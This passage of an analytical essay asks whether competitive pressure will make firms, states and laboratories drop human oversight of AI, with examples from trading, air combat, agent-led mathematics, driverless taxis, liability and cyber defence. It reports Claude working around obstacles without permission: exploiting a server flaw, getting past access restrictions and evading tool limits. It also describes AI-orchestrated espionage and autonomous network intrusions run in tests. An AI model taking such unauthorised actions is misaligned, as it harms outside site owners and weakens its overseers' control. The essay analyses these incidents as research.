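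Taken literally, the 88 percent figure means that if the lab had sent its engineers home, only about one change in eight would have turned out as before. That is strong evidence that people were still useful in software. It is weaker evidence of how much human effort those changes took, since steering could mean a short instruction about which bug to fix or hours of correcting bad code. The figure also doesn't show how good the code would have been without the engineers. Finding that out would take an experiment that let some changes through without them.

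Writing code may be only a small part of the time it takes to turn an idea into a finished model. That would explain how AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. If so, removing the engineers who review that code would also speed up research only a little, as long as researchers still had to wait for large training runs to finish.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless things changed quickly or the two statements are about different things. But recursive self-improvement here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which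 is a form of augmentation, so a rival that kept all its people could use AI in the same way. Premise 1 concerns only the additional gain from removing the scientists, and a lab can speed up a great deal with AI before it learns how large that gain is.

Tests of what a model can do won't settle this either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated AI research. They propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. This is close to applying the $1,000 test to a whole company, and it has a similar weakness. A lab that spends nearly everything on computing power may still depend on a few people whose decisions determine whether the money is well spent.

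## Where the gain is decisive and where it is not

A gain from switching to autonomous AI is decisive when rivals who keep their people lose the customers, territory or research position they had. If a freight broker dismisses its reviewers and doubles its profit but its rivals keep their customers, the gain is not decisive. Decisive gains are more likely in fields where the fastest firm takes everything, however small its lead, than in fields where a firm that is 10 percent cheaper wins only a few more customers and its rivals survive.

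Four questions help to predict which kind of gain a field offers:

1. Do machines settle the contest faster than a person can react?
2. Can a machine check the results?
3. Does a lead compound, so that being ahead helps an actor get further ahead?
4. Do slow physical, legal or social steps cap the gain?

People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In a contest shorter than that, as in parts of missile defence, a person can't approve actions or intervene in time. Automatic checking also matters, because it lets an actor drop its human reviewers without letting mistakes through.

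But an actor may drop its reviewers even when nothing replaces them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of having a person check the result stays high because human time is scarce. Where automation is cheap and checking is expensive, they expect firms to use unchecked work, since the firm keeps the gain and others bear part of the harm. They therefore call today's human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable. They also doubt that AI can do the checking, because similar systems share blind spots. This is a theoretical prediction about what firms will find profitable, and it gives little evidence on whether the gain would ruin rivals who keep checking.

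### Electronic trading

Stock exchanges are the clearest case of a contest too fast for people. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) documents 18,520 sudden price swings across many stocks between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day, each shorter than 1.5 seconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares such swings in 2007 and 2008, when people and machines traded side by side, with those in 2014 and 2021, when machines did almost all the trading. Researchers still dispute what causes the swings, and human traders may play a part, but staff have little chance to step in whatever the cause.

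Some firms compete on speed alone. When a price moves on one exchange, quotes elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms race to trade against the old quotes, while the firms that posted them race to cancel. The Bank for International Settlements edition of *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* finds about one race a minute for each stock in London's FTSE 100 index, and these races make up about a fifth of trading volume. They most often last 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so a trader who had to approve each order would lose every one.

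The gain therefore decides who wins the races, but the races have little effect on the rest of the market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that an average race is worth about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can move, and that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. For everyone else, the races work like a tax of 0.5 basis points, or $5 on every $100,000 traded. A pension fund whose managers still choose the shares themselves can pay that and keep trading.

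A lead in speed does not last either. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* describes a new cable between the Chicago and New York markets. One observer said that anyone trading in both had to use it "or they're dead". Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete, cutting the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. The races have still concentrated the business. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses. But those firms have to keep spending to maintain their position.

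The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how such a market can fail and how a rule can slow the failure. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, US regulators traced the crash to a trader trying to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a kind of bet on the American stock market. The trader used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it also rises when machines trade the same contracts back and forth.

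According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon. At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the algorithm went on selling until 2.51. People took much longer to understand what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months later.

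Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to work out what is going on, but it is a very long time for trading software. The pause also applied to everyone, so no firm lost its place by obeying it. After the crash, regulators extended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* argues for a more permanent measure, in which an exchange would collect orders and execute them together at fixed intervals, perhaps once a second, so that being a millionth of a second faster would gain almost nothing. Rules like these work because every order has to pass through the exchange, and armies have no comparable intermediary.

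### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot, who never scored a hit, five times out of five. The simulator favoured the program by giving it its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft might not have. The program also took head-on gun shots that air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision.

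DARPA then tested AI programs in real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, some against a crewed F-16. At 1,200 miles an hour, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, a distance they would cover in just over a second. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI on a Gripen E fighter at longer range, where pilots fire missiles before they can see the other aircraft. The AI manoeuvred by itself and then signalled to the pilot when to fire.

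A pilot who had to approve each turn and each burst of gunfire in a close dogfight would lose it, so the gain from autonomy there is probably decisive. The Gripen tests suggest that the gain shrinks with distance. When a missile flies for a minute or more, taking two seconds to approve the launch is a disadvantage, but it may not decide the battle. Air forces also run out of aircraft, fuel and missiles, which software doesn't replace. An air force with better AI pilots gets further ahead mainly by destroying its enemy's aircraft, which could happen within days in a real war.

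### Mathematics by agents

Mathematics comes closest to perfect automatic checking. Software can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but that statement is usually a tiny part of the text.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched them on 1 September 2026. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly released model, then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

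The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or between eight and nine a second, which was too fast for any person to read and approve each one. But OpenAI staff made several important decisions. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes autonomous agents working under mathematicians' direction.

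Removing the mathematicians would have saved very little time, because they gave only a few instructions in 88 hours. The speed came from having no people in the individual steps. A rival that read every message could not have kept up, but one that used people only to choose problems and approaches could have matched OpenAI if it had a similar model and enough money. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, including on other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) spent on Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

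The lead over other researchers was also short. Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival company Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, and a dispute over credit followed. Once OpenAI had published its proof, every other laboratory could use it. After such a result, a company keeps its reputation and, more importantly, the model that produced the result.

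### Driverless taxis

*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026.

Waymo's safety record is strong. The company reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, but from crash reports that US law requires, and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways.

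Waymo's cars still get some help from people. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They give advice when a car's software requests it, but the software can reject the advice, and they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of assistants' time per ride. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about such staff, considers their role important and poorly understood, and wants stricter safeguards for cars without a backup driver on board.

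Waymo has removed nearly all the driving labour and made its cars safer, but it still does not dominate. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Cars, depots and expansion cost a great deal even without drivers. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter were without a passenger.

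Regulators can also stop the service wherever they choose. Popa reports that in November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles after similar incidents in May. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways until the company could show that they handle such situations, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else too. Its good average record over hundreds of millions of miles did not prevent the ban, partly because that average did not measure how the cars performed on freeways.

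### AI research

AI research moves slowly enough for people to take part, since a new model takes months and its developers have time to meet and argue about it. But unlike products in other fields, an AI model can help make its successor, so even a modest gain from removing people from the work might grow.

Suppose each new generation of models takes a laboratory 12 months, with 8 spent on experiments and training runs and 4 on human decisions and review. If one laboratory removes its people and its decisions get no worse, it finishes a generation in 8 months. After three years it has completed four generations and its rivals three, which is a useful lead but one they could still overcome.

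Now suppose that in every laboratory, each generation also shortens the experiments and training for the next by 20 percent, while the rivals' 4 months of human work stay the same. The first laboratory then completes ten generations in three years, and its rivals still complete three. This acceleration could not last long, because chips and electricity would run short. But the example shows why people disagree so strongly about AI research, since the result depends mainly on whether better AI can shorten the slow steps, and much less on how long the human work takes.

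The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind still needs people for most code changes, which counts against the assumption that a laboratory could drop them without making worse decisions. Its chief's later remarks on recursive self-improvement support the idea that gains compound, but not that a laboratory could do without people. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes shows that agents can sustain difficult research for days. It also shows how quickly a laboratory's tools can change, since OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. But that version came from training already under way, not from anything the agents had discovered.

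AI research also has no check as reliable as Lean. A laboratory can measure within hours whether a new training method raises a test score, but it takes much longer to find out whether the resulting model is useful or does what its owners want. Agents working without people would probably make the fastest progress on whatever the tests measure, which may not be what gives a laboratory power over its rivals.

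### Fields that have to wait

In most other fields, people are not the slowest part of the process. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival has to run for at least five years, even if an AI designed it in an afternoon. A builder has to wait for deliveries, inspections and permits. A diplomat who drafts a treaty in a minute still needs the other government to agree, and a lawyer who writes a brief instantly still has to wait for the hearing.

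Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn at full scale from mistakes that might kill people. Testing in advance doesn't remove this problem. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate to its developer but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors spotting the sepsis first.

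Some of these limits are firmer than others. A government can abolish permits, shorten trials or let software replace judges, but it cannot make a tumour grow faster. Legal limits therefore protect the balance only among actors who live under similar laws, or who would lose something by abandoning them. A state that let AI decide its court cases might save money but would probably lose some investors who rely on fair courts.

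Some work loses its value if a person doesn't do it. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play each other. Much the same is probably true of therapists, nannies and priests, though some customers will accept a cheaper machine.

| Field | Too fast for people? | Can a machine check results? | Does a lead compound? | What caps the gain? |
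|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading | Yes | Mostly | Little | Small prize, rules that slow everyone |
| Close air combat | Yes | Only in simulation | Yes, if it destroys rival forces | Aircraft, fuel and missiles |
| Machine-checked mathematics | No | Yes | Little after publication | Cost of computing |
| Driverless taxis | Yes in traffic, no in business | Partly | Somewhat, through data | Permits, vehicles and capital |
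| AI research | No | Partly | Perhaps strongly | Chips, electricity and training time |
| Clinical trials | No | Partly | Little | Biology and regulators |
| Construction | No | Partly | Little | Materials, sites and permits |
| Diplomacy and courts | No | Rarely | Little | Consent and fair procedure |
| Work where customers want a person | No | Rarely | Little | The customers' preference |

### From one field to another

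Premise 2 needs only one decisive contest, but that contest has to matter for power in general. Winning every trading race in the world would not be enough, because the races are worth only about $5 billion a year in total. Hong reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly $5 billion every nine days. A firm could dominate the races and still be unable to outbid a large AI company for chips.

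Air combat leads to power more directly, because a country that controls the sky can destroy targets on the ground. It still needs enough aircraft, and an opponent with nuclear weapons may not give in after losing its air force.

A lead in AI research would carry over to more fields than any other lead, because a better model can trade, fly, prove theorems and drive. It would also be easier to keep than a lead in mathematics. OpenAI published its proof but not the model behind it, so rivals could build on the mathematics without being able to produce more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better methods give people power only after they build applications and organisations adopt them, which took decades with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

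That answer is weaker against an actor that has removed its people, because such an actor has no staff to retrain and few habits to change. It still has to deal with customers, suppliers, courts and building sites, which give its rivals time to notice and respond. Its quickest way around them would be work done almost entirely in software, such as cyberattacks or further AI research, where a laboratory could use its lead before most outsiders knew about that lead.

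## Errors, liability and insurance as reasons to keep people

An actor that removes its reviewers will make mistakes they would have caught. Premise 3 of the instability argument is that, for at least one actor, the losses from those mistakes do not cancel the gain from removing reviewers. Whether that is true depends on how many mistakes the reviewers prevent, how large a loss each one would cause, and how much of that loss the actor would bear.

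### When removing a reviewer pays

A self-interested actor gains by removing a reviewer when

saved cost + value of speed > *s* × Δ*p* × *L*

Here Δ*p* is the extra chance of an error without the reviewer, *L* is the loss an error causes, and *s* is the share of that loss the actor bears. Suppose speed is worth nothing to the freight brokers and each broker bears the whole loss (*s* = 1). A €5 review that prevents one mistake per 1,000 shipments then pays only when a mistake costs more than €5,000. If the AI improves until reviewers prevent only one mistake per 100,000 shipments, the threshold rises to €500,000, and few truckloads are worth that much.

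The share *s* matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a broker ships chemicals, and a mistake could cause €50 million of damage. Human review costs €5 per shipment and lowers the chance of such a mistake by one in a million, so it prevents €50 of expected damage. But if the broker's company owns only €2 million and has no insurance, its owners can't lose more than that. Review then saves them only €2 per shipment, less than it costs, so they are better off without it. Limited liability, like better AI, therefore gives companies a reason to stop using human reviewers.

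The loss *L* can also grow, which strengthens the case for keeping people. If a firm raises the limit on invoices its software can pay from €500 to €50,000, the worst error becomes a hundred times more expensive. Copies of the same AI also tend to make the same mistake, so it may be repeated thousands of times. And the rule is based on averages, whereas many managers would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin.

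A firm can apply the rule to each type of case separately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a study of AI-assisted fact-checking that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Using the AI's predictions to assist people added almost nothing by comparison. Errors can therefore keep people in part of a process long after the rest has been automated, though that part will shrink if the AI becomes justifiably confident about more cases.

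### Is poorly controlled AI bad business?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep people in control of AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that poorly controlled AI will err too often to make business sense. They once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason.

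They accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting corners on safety, as American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once did. They think this happens when companies can make others pay for accidents, and stops when regulation makes the companies pay. In the rule, such regulation raises *s*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, while Uber had to sell a driverless car unit that was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in success. These are only three companies, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so they are weak evidence of what customers alone would have done. The example does suggest that carelessness can badly hurt a company where crashes are public and a regulator can stop the business.

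Narayanan and Kapoor also do not quite defend augmentation. They think that requiring a person to approve every action would destroy much of the benefit of automation, and that either the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. In the payment example, these controls would put the clerk on the loop at best. They largely agree with Gwern on the narrow question of whether approving each action can survive competition.

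Catalini and colleagues doubt that markets will reliably punish poor control of AI. AI output can meet every target a firm measures and still fail to do what people wanted, so harm may build up before anyone notices it. They want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses, so that reckless firms don't outcompete careful ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI is less reliable than its test scores imply and that safety-critical fields adopt it slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much change AI will bring.

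Errors may also stop being a reason to keep people. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with people from both sides of that debate, predicts that through at least 2029, rare but persistent errors will keep AI unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability. It also argues that AI should not control critical systems autonomously. A balance among AI-augmented humans would have to last well beyond 2029 to give Buterin the decade or more he hopes for.

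Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect organisations to change more slowly than AI does. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That is a good reason for a laboratory to keep its researchers now. But Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they criticise resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Their case for keeping people rests on the errors people prevent, so it weakens wherever AI makes fewer errors.

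### What failures have cost

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nobody checked a technician's work. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US market regulator, the technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, that could no longer detect when it had completed an order. On 1 August the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

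The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. The loss was so large that a $400 check would have been worth it even if it prevented such a failure only once in a million installations.

The people watching the system were much less useful. The system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on people to notice problems, since it gave no alerts and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. When staff tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Knight needed a person to check the software before it went live and automatic limits to stop it afterwards, because nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second.

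The company bore most of the cost itself. A settlement announced by the SEC (2013) added a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of the trading loss, and Knight's parent company merged with a rival within a year. Even so, human traders did not return to the market. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. It fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

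In customer service, each mistake costs little, but there can be many. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one, though the AI still did most of the work. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot, after the staff union said calls were increasing.

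These reversals support the claim that using poor AI is bad for business. They also show that a company risks little by trying AI, because it can rehire people within months and test a better model the following year.

Some mistakes have very little consequence for the actor, even when they affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of action that its AI model, Claude, took without permission. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

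In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. If nobody had traced such an action to Anthropic, the company would have borne none of the harm to the website's owner. The share *s* therefore depends both on the law and on whether anyone finds out who caused the harm.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic gave up live web access in its internal evaluations. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of Anthropic's report (2026) adds that access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but ordinary users often give vague instructions, so it also relies on training and on software that screens what Claude does. These measures restrict the agents without requiring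 a person to review each action.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Courts have so far been reluctant to excuse companies that blame their software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

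It is less clear how the companies involved should share the cost of damages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats it as an open question whether an AI system's developer or its buyer should be accountable. A revised EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so injured people will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence, though they will still have to show that the product was defective. The EU's AI Act will separately require human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027.

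Insurance can correct for limited liability. If the chemical broker had to insure against the full €50 million, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least €50 more for each unreviewed shipment, so the broker would keep paying €5 for a reviewer. But this works only if the law requires enough cover and the insurer can estimate the risk. New AI systems have short track records, and an error in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

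Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A large company without cover has to bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to keep human reviewers, but a company with almost nothing to lose has little reason to change how it works.

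Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay when an AI performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits of them. Insurers like these could make companies more careful, but they have no particular reason to prefer people. If they find from their claims data that agents make fewer expensive mistakes alone than with people, they will charge less to insure agents working alone.

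Regulators can also decide that an AI no longer needs a reviewer. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can act without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the AI. Renewing a prescription is a much narrower decision than making a diagnosis, but the trial shows that the law and an insurer can both support ending human review after an initial period.

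### Paying people to stay attentive

A firm that wants to keep its reviewers still has to get them to review carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this becomes more expensive as AI gets better. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, calls this a "human-AI contracting paradox".

Suppose reading an item carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at €1. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a reward for each correct result. If the AI gets one item in 100 wrong and careful reading catches every mistake, reading raises the chance of earning the reward by one percentage point. The reward has to be at least €100 for reading to be worth the effort. If the AI gets only one item in 1,000 wrong, the reward has to be at least €1,000. The employer would pay nearly all of these rewards for items that the AI got right by itself.

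*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If *p* is the AI's error rate and pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated schemes that depend only on accuracy don't solve the problem, although the payment may grow more slowly. Random spot checks don't solve it either, because the AI will have got nearly all the checked items right.

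The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer could in theory fine a reviewer €1,000 for each missed mistake, but few people would accept such a job. Like the chemical broker, the reviewer can't pay for the damage they might cause. Dismissal works as a kind of fine, but only up to the value of the job. The model also leaves out people who are careful because they take pride in their work. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails.

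Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes for reviewers to find. If 2 percent of items contain one and the reviewer earns €50 for correcting each, a careful reviewer earns an average of €1 per item however good the AI is. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

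This solves the motivation problem but doesn't make the reviewer worth keeping. If the AI makes one real mistake in 100,000 items, spending €1 per item on the reviewer's attention costs €100,000 for each real mistake caught. The firm should stop reviewing unless a mistake would cost it more than that.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms facing the paradox may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Competition makes the last choice hard to sustain, because a rival with the better AI could drop its reviewers and still make fewer mistakes. A more promising approach is to use AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers adjust their effort to how good they believe the AI is, which they may misjudge.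 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires.

### Actors that do not pay for their errors

Liability and insurance give criminals little reason to keep people. If a fraudster's AI sends a million messages and gets most of them wrong, the fraudster loses almost nothing. The victims bear the harm from the messages that succeed, and no insurer or regulator can require the fraudster to have a person review the AI's work.

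A company that operates legally can also have little to lose. Suppose a failing start-up has €1 million left. It could release an unsupervised agent with a 10 percent chance of earning €100 million and a 90 percent chance of causing €20 million of damage. On average, this would leave society €8 million worse off. But the owners would gain about €9 million on average, because they can lose only the €1 million they have left.

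Large AI companies have much more to lose, but no company could pay for the worst accidents feared from advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if it had already destroyed civilisation. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest losses, even for rich companies. A laboratory that expects a decisive advantage from removing its people may also place an enormous value on speed, which counts against keeping them.

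It is harder to say how far these pressures restrain states, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. States can change their own liability laws, and courts often can't make them pay for what their armed forces do. But a state suffers directly if its weapons kill its own soldiers or start a war by accident, so it has reasons other than lawsuits to keep people in some decisions. Those reasons weaken when a government believes it will lose a war unless it acts faster. Unlike most criminals and failing start-ups, such a government may also have the money, weapons and computing power to turn a gain in speed into a decisive advantage.

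## Whether defenders must automate too

Premise 4 of the instability argument is that rivals can answer a defector only by removing their own people. The best case for it, called the forcing claim, is about attacks. If an attack does its damage before a person can decide what to do, only an automatic defence can stop it, so one actor's switch to autonomous AI forces the same switch on everyone it might attack.

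Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and patch flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it if AI makes fraud subtler and far more common, and police may need it if criminals can send intelligent drones after anyone.

Taken literally, the comparison supports augmentation. A police car has an officer at the wheel who decides whom to chase and when to give up. Defenders may well need AI, but in a balanced augmentation world they would already have it. The forcing claim also requires the chase to be too fast for any driver. In other words, a person can stop an attack only if

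time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

Suppose an intruder needs 40 minutes to copy a company's customer records. The company notices after 5 minutes, its staff take 20 minutes to work out what is happening, and disconnecting the server takes another 5. They finish with 10 minutes to spare. If AI cuts the intruder's time to 12 minutes, the staff have only 2 minutes to work out what is happening, and few people could do that well. The company could automate the decision to disconnect the server, or it could make the records harder to reach, which would give its staff more time.

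### How fast the attacks are

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a spying campaign that it believes was the first large cyberattack without much human involvement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tricked Claude into helping. The group tried to get into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the attack's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match.

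People still chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Six decisions of ten minutes each would have added an hour. The attackers therefore got most of the speed of autonomous AI while still deciding whom to spy on, and a defender could divide the work similarly. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

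Newer models need less human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the takeover would take people 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

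Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off its safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

The lack of defenders matters most for premise 4. Since nobody interfered with the attacker, the test can't show whether people could have stopped the attack. Five hours is plenty of time for a person to disconnect a server, if somebody notices the attack, but many offices are empty most of the time. A five-hour attack that starts at a random moment in the week has about a 60 percent chance of starting and finishing while a nine-to-five office is closed.

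Round-the-clock staffing would solve this, but a thousand organisations would need more than 4,000 people to keep one person on duty at each. Attacking all of them would cost $50,000 if each attack cost as much as that fastest run. Sharing a monitoring service would narrow the gap considerably, but cost may still put more pressure on human defenders than speed does.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less sophisticated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so organisations that had fixed known problems were in a much better position, whether or not they had automated anything.

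### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

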